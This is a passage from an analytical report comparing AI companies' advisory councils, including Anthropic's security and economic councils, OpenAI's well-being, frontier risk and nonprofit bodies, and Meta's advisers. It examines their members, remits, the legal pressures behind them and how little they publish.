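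These pairs suggest that Anthropic wanted contacts in both parties as well as expertise. If it had wanted only expertise, it might have chosen one former head of the nuclear agency and given the other seat to, say, a specialist in satellite intelligence. The members' expertise doesn't overlap completely, however, since Hruby had also directed a national laboratory and worked on nuclear weapons science. Members from both parties may also notice when advice would appeal to only one party.

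Some of these former officials also had strong current interests. When the council began, Hodges and Kuiken were still serving on a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. Shanahan ran Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft manufacturer, and sat on the board of the defence contractor Leidos. Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cyber company. In 2019, campaigners objected to Gibbens partly because of ties to a defence business. On a national security council, the same kind of connection looks like a qualification, so anyone who dislikes it has to object to the council's subject, not just to one member.

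Richard Fontaine also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he can advise the company on government work as a council member and help choose members of its board as a trustee.

### What the companies want to know

The companies want advice on quite different things, including product design, research direction, work for governments and business growth.

OpenAI uses its well-being council mostly for advice on products. It wanted to discuss topics such as "how AI should behave in complex or sensitive situations" and which guardrails would best support people who use ChatGPT. At the first meeting, in October 2025, it introduced the members to the teams they would advise. Before forming the council, OpenAI had asked some of its members which parental controls to build first. A psychologist may be able to answer practical questions like these from knowledge she already has.

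Anthropic's higher education board, which Anthropic (2025) announced with a set of courses, also advises on products. Its chair is Rick Levin, a former president of Yale who later ran the online course company Coursera. In C# Corner's *Anthropic launches education board and AI Fluency courses*, Levin described the job as advising the company "as it develops ethically sound policies and products" for universities. The language resembles that of the older boards, but this board and some of the other newer councils may have developed more from customer panels than from ethics boards. Software companies use such panels to help them make products that schools will buy. Government Technology compares Anthropic's board with those set up by makers of school software. Otus had formed an AI advisory board with teachers, principals and administrators from more than 20 school districts, and Frontline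 Education had formed one so that district leaders could join pilots and influence product design.

The economists advise Anthropic on research. According to Verdict, their work supports the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how AI is affecting employment and the economy, and they help choose what it should investigate next. One member, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, told Hendrick that his role was to "provide research guidance" and to comment on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact. He takes no pay, to stay independent as a researcher.

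This advice concerns what Anthropic measures, and only indirectly what it sells. Around that time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the possibility that AI could eliminate many entry-level office jobs. The economists could help the company detect such losses sooner and describe them accurately. Their announced remit does not include advising on whether Anthropic should release its models more slowly if the losses appear. They might still offer an opinion, and better figures could help a government decide to act, but this influence would be less direct.

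The national security council has the most commercial role of Anthropic's three bodies. Its members are to help "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Anthropic (2025) also wanted them to deepen its partnerships with the public sector and to support industry standards for responsible work on national security. Finding applications and partners helps a company win contracts, but good standards would restrain Anthropic as well as its rivals. Those standards might also favour whichever company helped to write them.

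Reuters reported that the council's aim was closer ties with Washington and allied governments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* went further and described the council as Anthropic's way of securing its place in a rich market. It pointed out that Anthropic already had Claude Gov, a version of its model that "refuses less" when handling sensitive or classified material. Former intelligence lawyers could advise well on how much less it should refuse. Anthropic's announcement does not mention that question, although a discussion of responsible applications could easily include it.

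Reuters noted in August 2025 that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a council devoted to national security. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI instead appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He will explain to its teams what security institutions need and work with leaders in government and industry. One former official inside the company can do part of the work that Anthropic gives to eleven outsiders, and attracts less attention as someone who might restrain the company.

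The Frontier Risk Council's remit is closer to the questions that Axon's board used to handle. OpenAI wants its members to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. The company was planning to give vetted cyber defenders stronger tools than other customers would get, and had not yet decided which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict. Advice on that decision could limit who gets a product as well as improve the product. OpenAI wrote that what it learned would "directly inform our evaluations and safeguards". This is a stronger promise than it made about the well-being council, but it does not oblige the company to consult the Frontier Risk Council.

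### Meta's four advisers

Meta's group differs from the others because it advises on the business itself. NDTV described it as a product advisory council that would meet Meta's management from time to time. NDTV and The Canadian Press' *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke joins Meta advisory council* (2024) list the same four members: Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe; Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify; Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; and Charlie Songhurst, an investor who previously worked at Microsoft. None of them took a fee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had come to "deeply respect" them.

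Meta asked its advisers for their views on "technological advancements, innovation, and strategic growth opportunities", in a passage quoted by The AI Report. The announced remits of ATEAC and OpenAI's well-being council did not include growth. According to The AI Report, Meta's advisers, unlike its directors, were not elected by shareholders and had no legal responsibilities to the company.

Business Insider pointed out that Meta had disbanded its Responsible AI division six months earlier and that all four advisers were white men. The division and the council had different jobs, and the timing alone does not show that Meta replaced one with the other. A council of executives can give useful advice on safety, but Meta did not list safety among the council's subjects, and it chose nobody whose profession was to study harm.

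By the summer of 2025, three of the four had taken formal positions at Meta. Songhurst joined its board of directors in January and Collison in April. Friedman joined the staff that summer to help lead the company's new superintelligence lab. As directors, Songhurst and Collison had votes and legal duties that they lacked as advisers.

These moves show that a seat on an advisory council can lead to real power, at least when the chief executive picks people he already admires. They do not show that the group's advice changed anything, because Zuckerberg might have recruited the same men anyway. They also make the group less credible as a source of outside criticism, because someone who might soon join a company's board or staff has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders.

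Meta's group also weakens the claim that each newer council has one subject, because technology, innovation and growth cover nearly everything a technology company does. The Frontier Risk Council will start with cybersecurity, but OpenAI intends it to expand into other fields later. If both count as general bodies, along with ATEAC and Axon's board, four of the seven main bodies have general remits. Two bodies picked at random from the seven would both be general two times in seven, so the fact that both older boards were general is very weak evidence of a difference between generations. If Axon's board instead counts as a single-subject body, because it dealt only with policing, the claimed difference does not hold for one of the two older boards either.

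### The case for one subject

A narrow remit makes better use of advisers' time. Axon's board members had found they didn't have enough time to cover everything the company made. An expert on adolescent development who is asked about one feature for teenagers can give useful advice right away, and OpenAI can pass it to the team building the feature.

Good people may also be easier to recruit. A researcher can help Anthropic measure the effect of AI on wages without seeming to approve of everything else the company does. Korinek's reason for refusing payment suggests some researchers care about keeping some distance from the company.

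Limiting a council to a single subject should also reduce fights over values, though it will not prevent them. When Google's employees objected to James's views, the company could not dismiss those views as irrelevant to the job, because ATEAC was supposed to consider fairness. A company could more plausibly do so for a member of a council on, for instance, measuring productivity, though critics could still object that a seat honours whoever holds it.

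Specialists on one subject disagree too. Belanger found a wide range of opinion in public remarks by members of the well-being council. De Choudhury had told the New York Times that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine could be better than none. Mohr worried about chatbots that pose as therapists because there were too many ways for them to "go off the rails". Cerioli thought that children who grow up with machines that always agree with them might become unable to cope with contradiction. Przybylski had co-written a study disputing the idea that internet access has broadly harmed mental health. Values affect all these positions, but a good study could change some of these members' minds, whereas no study could have settled whether James deserved a seat at Google.

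### What a narrow remit can leave out

The main objection to the newer councils' remits is that companies ask how to make or use a product well and seldom whether it should exist. OpenAI asks its well-being council what healthy interaction with ChatGPT looks like, which assumes that people will interact with it. Anthropic asks former officials to find good applications of its models in intelligence work, but does not publicly ask them which applications it should refuse. Jake Metcalf similarly complained after ATEAC's collapse that companies prefer to ask how to make or use a product well.

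A council with a narrow subject can still take up broad questions. Axon's board dealt only with police technology, yet it voted against the Taser drone. The mathematicians' group has an even narrower subject. When OpenAI wanted advice on how to release a large number of new mathematical results, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) provided it, but first asked AI labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The members went beyond OpenAI's question and objected to the activity that had prompted it.

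They were free to do so in public because, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they belong to no company's council and take no payment for the work. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* also calls the group independent. Members of a company's own council may raise equally basic objections in private meetings, so the absence of such objections from an announced remit is weak evidence of what members discuss. But if they do raise one, the company can treat it as beyond what it asked for.

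A second problem is that councils can lack relevant expertise, because the company decides which parts of a subject are important. A month before OpenAI announced its well-being council, dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged the company to consult people who knew the field, yet none of the eight members specialised in it. De Choudhury came closest. According to Belanger, De Choudhury found in a 2023 study, partly funded by a suicide prevention charity, that therapy chatbots recognised suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

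OpenAI could answer that it gets this expertise elsewhere, since its Global Physician Network includes clinicians who work on crisis intervention and test how ChatGPT responds in real situations. That is a fair reply to the charge that nobody qualified was looking at the problem, but a weaker reply to the complaint about the council, which was supposed to advise on the company's broader approach to well-being. The council's early discussions covered what well-being is and how ChatGPT might "empower" people, and Belanger thought OpenAI was initially more interested in the benefits than the risks. A suicide prevention specialist on the council might have insisted on starting with a different topic.

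Some questions also fall between specialties. Telling parents that their child is in distress may protect the child, but it also discloses something the child typed in private. OpenAI says it will not always notify parents when a teenager expresses an intent to self-harm, so it has to decide when safety outweighs privacy. The council's psychologists can advise on how a teenager might react, but none of its eight members has privacy as an announced specialty, whereas Google had invited a privacy researcher to ATEAC. Similarly, Anthropic has economists to advise on AI's effects on workers and former officials to advise on its use in intelligence, but it has not publicly asked either group how AI-assisted intelligence analysis could affect the people whose messages it covers.

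A broad remit would not guarantee that anyone raised these questions. ATEAC had one, but Google planned to spend the council's first day on a single face recognition policy. Companies could keep their specialised councils and fill many of the gaps by letting members add agenda items or invite people from other fields. OpenAI will face the problem again if it widens the Frontier Risk Council as planned. Members chosen for their expertise in defending computer networks would have no special knowledge of biological weapons, for example, so the council would need others who did.

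## What leads a company to convene a council?

The fourth claim under test is that companies form single-subject councils because of lawsuits and regulators. If so, the legal pressure should have come before the decision to form the council and should concern the council's subject. Only OpenAI's well-being council comes close to meeting both conditions, but OpenAI began planning it earlier than news of the launch suggested.

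### OpenAI's well-being council

CNBC's *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* reported the council's launch on 14 October 2025 alongside two earlier events. In August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. OpenAI had begun to assemble the council before either event.

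On 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was "convening an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development, and HCI" (human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines). Most of the people it named in October come from these three fields. OpenAI also admitted recent faults in its product, which are the earliest prompt on record. An update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and the company had withdrawn it. GPT-4o had also sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

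OpenAI wrote at the launch that it had started consulting many of the experts informally "earlier this year", but it has not given an exact date. It consulted them on matters including how to word the notice parents get when a teenager may be in distress.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their son Adam had died in April, aged 16. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them. OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), conceding that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also repeated, in almost the same words as three weeks earlier, that it was convening an advisory group.

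In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages and require parental consent for minors. They also wanted ChatGPT to end any conversation that turned to methods of self-harm, and OpenAI to tell parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. An independent monitor would audit the company quarterly. If the monitor reported that OpenAI was breaking the court's order, the court could punish the company, whereas an advisory council has no court to enforce its advice.

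The council could not help OpenAI much against the charge of negligence either, because that depends mainly on what the company did before Adam died. It would be more useful for persuading a judge or regulator that OpenAI was already improving and did not need new orders.

### What the attorneys general and the FTC wanted

The day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025) explains that they were reacting to internal Meta documents that had allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The attorneys general demanded that every company adopt policies to stop its chatbots from sexualising children, and threatened to hold companies responsible for knowingly harming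 children.

Two attorneys general had much more leverage over OpenAI because the company needed their approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its mission as well as its shareholders' interests. They were Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. In the first week of September they met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington. On 5 September they told the company in a letter that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" and that their offices would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They also reminded OpenAI's board that the restructuring was "subject to review", as Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* notes.

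That same week, on 2 September, OpenAI publicly named the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which introduced the council as part of a 120-day plan that also included parental controls.

Nine days later, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to conduct broad studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose" (FTC, 2025), so the order was not an accusation. The companies still had to answer, and a company official had to swear to the answers.

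The questions went beyond mental health. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required companies to report monthly revenue from each product by age group, and any plans to make users chat more often or for longer. Companies had to describe how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors, and list the age-checking methods they had considered, with their reasons for rejecting any. The FTC also asked for user complaints and for documents about concerns that employees had raised.

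Several of the FTC's questions bear directly on the council. The agency asked for the job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials of the people mainly responsible for deciding which harms to look for, and whether they worked for the company or for someone else. It asked the same about the people who considered ways of reducing those harms, which by its definition include parental controls. OpenAI had consulted some of the council's members on parental controls, so it might have been able to name them in its answer, but only if they had contributed enough to that work. Joining the council would not have been enough by itself.

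Companies had 45 days to reply to the FTC's order. If the FTC served the order on the day it announced the inquiry, OpenAI's reply was due on 26 October, 12 days after the council's launch. A company in that position has a good reason to announce a council of well-qualified people, but the inquiry cannot be why OpenAI decided to have one, because OpenAI had announced the group more than five weeks before the inquiry and had named it nine days before.

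### What the pressure may have changed

The lawsuit also came too late to explain OpenAI's decision to gather experts. It is harder to rule out that Bonta and Jennings influenced the decision. They had spent months on their review, and OpenAI had dropped its original restructuring plan in May after talks with their offices. They said they were interested in how OpenAI would oversee safety, but it is unclear how much that interest concerned teenagers before the deaths became public.

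OpenAI could also see lawsuits coming. The Tech Justice Law Project had already helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Even if a particular lawsuit was filed too late to have prompted OpenAI's council, fear of being sued could still have been a reason for convening it.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI started consulting experts because ChatGPT had failed in ways the company knew about, and that legal pressure then made it worthwhile to name, enlarge and publicise the group. OpenAI has said that it looked for more experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction when it formalised the council, but did not cite the lawsuit as the reason.

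The council's role seems to have stayed the same or become slightly vaguer between September and October, which suggests that the pressure did not make OpenAI more willing to be bound by advice. In September OpenAI wrote that the members would help it "set priorities" and design safeguards, and would advise on its product, research and policy decisions. By the October launch, their job was to advise, "pose questions" and help define healthy interactions. Neither version required OpenAI to consult the council or respond to its advice.

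On 23 September, before the launch, Bonta told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The council may have contributed to that impression, but the promised parental controls answered his concern about children more directly. Two weeks after the launch, Delaware News announced that Jennings had finished her review. Among other conditions, OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

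Companies can also respond to the same scrutiny without a council. Meta, for example, had recently introduced controls to stop its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers and to direct the teenagers to expert help.

### Anthropic's national security council

Anthropic's reasons for forming its council of former officials in August 2025 were mainly commercial and political. In July it had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon to develop AI tools for defence. Sriram also reported for Reuters that the company would enlarge the council as its partnerships with public institutions grew. That plan fits a council meant to help with a growing group of customers better than one meant to satisfy a court or a regulator.

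Anthropic had government business to protect beyond the one contract. It had built Claude Gov for classified work and advertised the models' skill with intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Tom's Hardware reported that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, was already using them. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for a symbolic $1. That price only makes sense as an investment in later business, and former senators and defence officials know how agencies choose what to buy.

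Anthropic's public language fits this. Intelligence Community News, which stayed close to the company's wording, wrote that the council would help the United States and allied democracies keep their technological lead "in an era of strategic competition". Tom's Hardware suspected that Anthropic also hoped people from the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies might help it get scarce computing power and favourable policies. That is a journalist's inference, though a reasonable one.

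A Pentagon contract does not automatically lead a company to form a council. Google, OpenAI and xAI had received prototype contracts from the same Pentagon office as Anthropic, yet neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a comparable council. Anthropic chose to form one, and its contract made the council more useful.

### Forecasts, research and growth

OpenAI announced its Frontier Risk Council because of its own forecast about its models' cyber abilities. On 10 December 2025 the company wrote that it was preparing as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cyber capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for grading dangerous abilities, a model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws nobody has reported, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

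The forecast rested partly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the warning to the models' ability to work for longer periods, though he thought defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible. OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June and released a model it rated "High" in July, which was good reason to take the new forecast seriously.

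OpenAI's council is the clearest case of a company convening a council because of a risk it had identified itself. The company defined the danger level, predicted that its models would reach it, and made the council one of several responses. It also had commercial interests in the subject. It was testing Aardvark, a tool that finds and fixes security flaws, and was about to offer stronger models to vetted defenders, so the council's members would be the kind of people who might buy its products. OpenAI gave the forecast to Axios before anyone else, and a company that tells the public its products may help attackers will want to announce some safeguards at the same time.

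It is harder to tell what led Anthropic to convene its economic council. The company asked the economists to help with research on how AI affects work, and around that time its chief executive was volunteering gloomy predictions about office jobs. Politicians may have asked awkward questions in response, or privately beforehand. A lawsuit is an unlikely cause, since it is difficult to sue over job losses that have not yet happened.

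The four executives on Meta's council advise on technology and growth, which suggests that Meta convened it for business reasons, but a council's stated purpose is weak evidence of why a company created it.

### Why dates alone prove little

Considered alone, the timing of the launches fits the claim that legal pressure leads companies to convene councils. Anthropic launched its national security council two days after 44 attorneys general wrote to it. OpenAI launched its well-being council a month after the FTC's order. It announced the Frontier Risk Council in the same week that, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from OpenAI and other companies.

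But both times, the attorneys general wrote about chatbots that had harmed vulnerable people. Former defence officials and cyber defenders can do little about that. Going by the dates therefore gives the wrong answer for two of the three councils.

Announcing a council close to a lawsuit or inquiry does not show that legal pressure prompted it, because frontier labs are under some legal pressure at almost any date. When the FTC announced its inquiry, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI were already facing what Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called "a handful of lawsuits" over chatbot companions. Anthropic had faced a class action over copyright that summer. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's consumer protection law.

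Requiring the legal pressure to match a council's subject as well as its date is a better test, but only the well-being council passes it. Five of the seven main bodies are newer, so a body picked at random would be a newer one five times in seven. This one case is therefore almost no evidence that the generations differ.

Even a good match does not establish a motive. OpenAI would have published much the same announcement whether it wanted better advice, a better reputation with Bonta, or both. A company's stated reasons are some evidence, but it chooses them for the public. Internal messages from the time would be stronger evidence.

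### Who applies the pressure

The companies that formed the earlier boards were under pressure too. Google formed its council, ATEAC, after its employees protested against Project Maven. More than 40 civil rights and other groups wrote to Axon's board when it first met. Axon had already appointed the board by then, so the letter was not the reason the company created it, but the groups were pressing Axon on the subject that took up most of the board's first year.

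The table sets out the circumstances in which each body began.

| Body | Began | Most relevant circumstance | Outsiders or staff involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon AI Ethics Board | April 2018 | Concern about face recognition on police cameras | Civil rights groups |
| Google's ATEAC | March 2019 | Protest over military work | Employees |
| Meta Advisory Group | May 2024 | Meta's search for growth | None clearly |
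| Anthropic Economic Advisory Council | April 2025 | Research on AI and jobs | None clearly |
| Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | August 2025 | Pentagon agreement | Government as customer |
| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | October 2025 | ChatGPT's failures with people in distress, then legal action | Bereaved parents, state attorneys general, the FTC |
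| OpenAI Frontier Risk Council | December 2025 | OpenAI's forecast of cyber risk | None clearly |

A better-supported difference is who applies the pressure. Staff and campaigners were the most visible critics of the companies that set up the earlier boards. Where the newer councils have a clear outside audience, it includes the government, either as an authority that can punish the company or as a customer. The audience for OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, which arose from the dispute over the company's restructuring, also included government officials.

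This pattern is based on only four of the seven main bodies, two from each generation. If two of those four had government audiences, there would be a one in six chance that both were the newer ones by coincidence. That is weak evidence, though stronger than the evidence for a difference in legal pressure.

The divide is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Campaigners are still active, and some now go to court. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, gave the Raines' lawyers technical help. Dozens of suicide prevention experts appealed directly to OpenAI, and mathematicians publicly protested its testing of their problems. Kay Coles James thought Google already had a political audience in mind in 2019, when she took her invitation as reassurance for conservatives.

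The source of the pressure on companies could help explain whom they now choose. Google's employees judged ATEAC by whether its members deserved the honour of a seat, so one unacceptable member was enough to end it. The FTC instead ordered companies to provide credentials and areas of expertise, and did not ask whether the people who assessed harm represented the public. A panel of psychology professors suits that request well. But OpenAI had chosen the fields it wanted before the order arrived, so the FTC cannot have determined them, and a company that simply wanted good advice about teenagers would have invited many of the same people.

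## What do the councils publish?

The FTC could order companies to describe the people who decide which harms to look for. Customers, journalists and researchers cannot, so they depend on what a company or its advisers choose to publish. An outsider would want to know who a council's members are, what is in its charter (the written rules on its subjects, terms of office and procedure), whether members are paid or have conflicts of interest, when it meets, what it has advised, and how the company replied.

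The table covers the five main newer councils and OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission. "None found" means nothing turned up in the company's announcements or in web and news searches. An entry of "Not checked" leaves the question open and is not a sign of secrecy.

| Body | Members | Charter | Pay and conflicts | Meeting dates | Advice | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Advisory Group | Four | Not checked | No fees; conflicts not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
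| Anthropic Economic Advisory Council | Eight at launch, then ten | Not checked | One member unpaid; others not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | Eleven | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI Nonprofit Commission | Four, plus a convener | Tasks and a deadline, but no fuller charter found | None found | Seven listening sessions, no dates found | Public report with ten recommendations | Short statement from the board, then a $50 million fund |
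| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight at launch, six by June 2026 | None found | None found | First session only, October 2025 | None found in the council's own words | None found |
| OpenAI Frontier Risk Council | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Members' names are the easiest information to find. OpenAI's page about its well-being council has a short biography of each member, but doesn't state how long members serve, who sets the agenda or whether members may discuss what they see. The biographies mention some outside interests, such as Dennis-Tiwary's games company, but not whether OpenAI pays the members. Axon's board, by contrast, disclosed what each of its members could earn.

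On the same page, OpenAI gives one example of advice, writing that members' feedback shaped the messages it sends to parents of teenagers in distress, so that the messages feel "caring and respectful". But OpenAI had consulted those members individually, so the advice did not come from the council as a body. Outsiders learned more about the council's advice from a leak to the press about an adult mode for ChatGPT.

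Anthropic's national security council may eventually have to make some of its work public. New India Abroad reports that the council's job includes shaping standards for security, ethics and compliance. Other companies cannot follow standards they have not seen, so outsiders could judge those standards even if the rest of the council's work stayed private.

### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

The commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work is the main exception to the claim that newer bodies do not publish. OpenAI (2025) announced it on 2 April, before naming any members, in *New commission to provide insight as OpenAI builds the world's best-equipped nonprofit*. The company promised that its board would consider the commission's insights as it reshaped the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025".

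The end of the year was also OpenAI's deadline for freeing its business from the nonprofit's control if it wanted to receive all of a $40 billion investment round, according to *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025). The company needed approval from Bonta, who as attorney general makes sure that charities in California use their assets for their original purposes. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing it for betraying its mission, and twelve former employees had asked the court to hear their criticism too. A group of nonprofits and labour organisations had petitioned Bonta to stop the plan.

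Goldman thought the commission could help OpenAI show that it still took its charitable mission seriously. The petition came about a week after OpenAI first announced the commission, so it cannot have prompted the commission. But OpenAI already needed Bonta's approval by then, and it wrote in the announcement that it particularly wanted to hear from communities in California.

The four advisers and their convener, Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, worked for about three months. *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, 2025) describes formal requests for input, seven community listening sessions and contact with more than 500 people and 100 organisations. According to the report, these organisations represent over 7 million Americans, though very few of them can have taken part. OpenAI gave the commissioners "unfettered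 access" to its most senior AI researchers. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the commissioners avoided all contact with Altman to protect their independence.

An appendix names the organisations that took part, from food banks and trade unions to groups that study the risks of AI. Those with close ties to the commissioners include the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the College Futures Foundation, which Lozano had recently led, and the California Endowment, where both Ross and Zingale had worked. Outsiders can see these ties only because the commission published the list. It made sense to ask these organisations about charity, but charities also stood to gain if the commission recommended giving them more money. The commissioners did not disclose whether OpenAI had paid them.

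The commissioners sent the report to OpenAI's board on 16 July 2025 and published it the next day. They wanted the nonprofit to fund community groups, teach people about AI and give the public more say in how it spent its money. They also recommended that a human always lead the nonprofit, that staff who award grants serve limited terms, and that the attorneys general keep their oversight.

OpenAI had asked for advice on philanthropy, but some of the advice it received was about its products and AI safety. The advisers wrote that any social media or content platform OpenAI built should limit disinformation and manipulation and protect users' right to dissent. They also wanted the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and for outsiders to test AI systems for weaknesses.

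### What OpenAI did with the report

In a short statement, OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners and called the contributions they had gathered "valuable input". The directors did not answer the recommendations one by one. The commission had asked that communities be able to trace how their input had shaped the nonprofit's actions, "or why it did not", which would in effect have obliged the nonprofit to respond.

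OpenAI did act quickly on one proposal. On 18 July, the day after the report came out, it announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organisations. It wrote in *A $50 million fund to build with communities* that it was "answering the call from the Commission" for immediate support. The fund was more than twice the $23 million in assets the nonprofit had reported for 2023. OpenAI had probably either seen the recommendation earlier or already planned something similar, since a company is unlikely to design such a fund overnight.

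OpenAI's account of where the idea for the fund came from has varied. When applications opened in September, OpenAI credited the commission's listening sessions, a national event for nonprofits, and conversations with groups such as the American Federation of Teachers. By June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) gave a simpler account, stating that the foundation had launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission".

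According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and in December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000. Recipients could spend the money as they wished, which fits the commission's request for grants based on trust. The remaining $9.5 million went to health and local journalism projects that use AI. One recipient, Every Cure, is using AI to match about 3,000 approved drugs with some 18,500 diseases. The foundation has committed a further $50 million for 2026.

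In their report, the commissioners proposed an emergency fund, designed with community partners, to rescue organisations whose other donors had withdrawn. OpenAI's fund instead favours organisations that want to work with AI, and applicants in 2026 must show a "genuine interest" in exploring it. Zingale had wanted money for theatre, art and health, so that OpenAI would support things people do with one another. Community arts became one of three focus areas in 2026, but the foundation is looking for arts groups that are exploring how AI can help them.

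The governance outcome partly matches the commission's advice, but the commission probably did not cause it. The commissioners wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, and the company had already dropped its original restructuring plan in May. The new structure, which took effect in October, left the company "technically under the control" of the foundation (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also formally committed to putting safety ahead of money. Bonta and Jennings could refuse to approve the restructuring without such terms, while the commission could only recommend them.

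Many of the other recommendations are hard to check. Readers can easily see whether OpenAI has created an emergency fund, but it is much harder to see whether it has become "a civic platform" or turned philanthropy into a civic institution. The commissioners wanted an independent author to grade OpenAI and its peers a year later, partly on whether the nonprofit had adopted the commission's proposed charter of values. The foundation published updates in 2026 on where the grants went, but it wrote them itself.

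Among the seven main bodies, only Axon's board, one of the two older ones, is known to have published reports by its own members. This is weak evidence of a difference between the generations, because a single publisher drawn at random from the seven would be an older board two times in seven. Counting the commission gives each generation one publisher, which makes it harder to claim that publishing was specific to the older boards. However, the commission was temporary and had to submit findings by a deadline, while a standing council can meet for years without finishing anything that a company would naturally release.

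### Two names missing from the well-being council

By June 2026, OpenAI's page about its well-being council no longer listed Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. OpenAI had also removed the description "eight-person" without adding a note about the change. The page still carried its original date, 14 October 2025, and thanked "this initial group", so a new reader would reasonably assume the council had begun with six people.

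Web and news searches found no explanation for the change. Because OpenAI has published no terms of office for the council, outsiders cannot tell whether departures after a few months are routine. By contrast, when nine members left Axon's board, they published their reasons the same day.

If the two have left, the council has lost some of its range of views, including Przybylski's doubts that internet access has broadly harmed mental health. Companies often lose advisers for ordinary reasons, and OpenAI may have replaced their expertise elsewhere. But anyone citing the council today as evidence of OpenAI's care would need to know whether they meant the original members or the current ones.

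### The Frontier Risk Council's missing record

Almost a year after OpenAI promised to say more about its Frontier Risk Council, searches find no members, meetings or advice. There is also no public confirmation that OpenAI has set up the council.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company manages severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general AI models. In the section on outside experts, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek their input when it assesses risks or decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The examples include independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards and expert opinions for the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The section does not mention the Frontier Risk Council, although advising on safeguards was to be the council's main job.

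This could mean that OpenAI never formed the council, that the council works privately, or that the company counts its members among the outside experts it "may" consult. The evidence does not strongly favour any of these explanations. In each case, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to form a council.

In the framework, OpenAI also commits to publishing a log of important changes to the document, with its reasons, within 30 days. A similar rule for councils would have required the company to explain the two missing names and the silence about the cyber defenders.

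### Confidential advice and public advice

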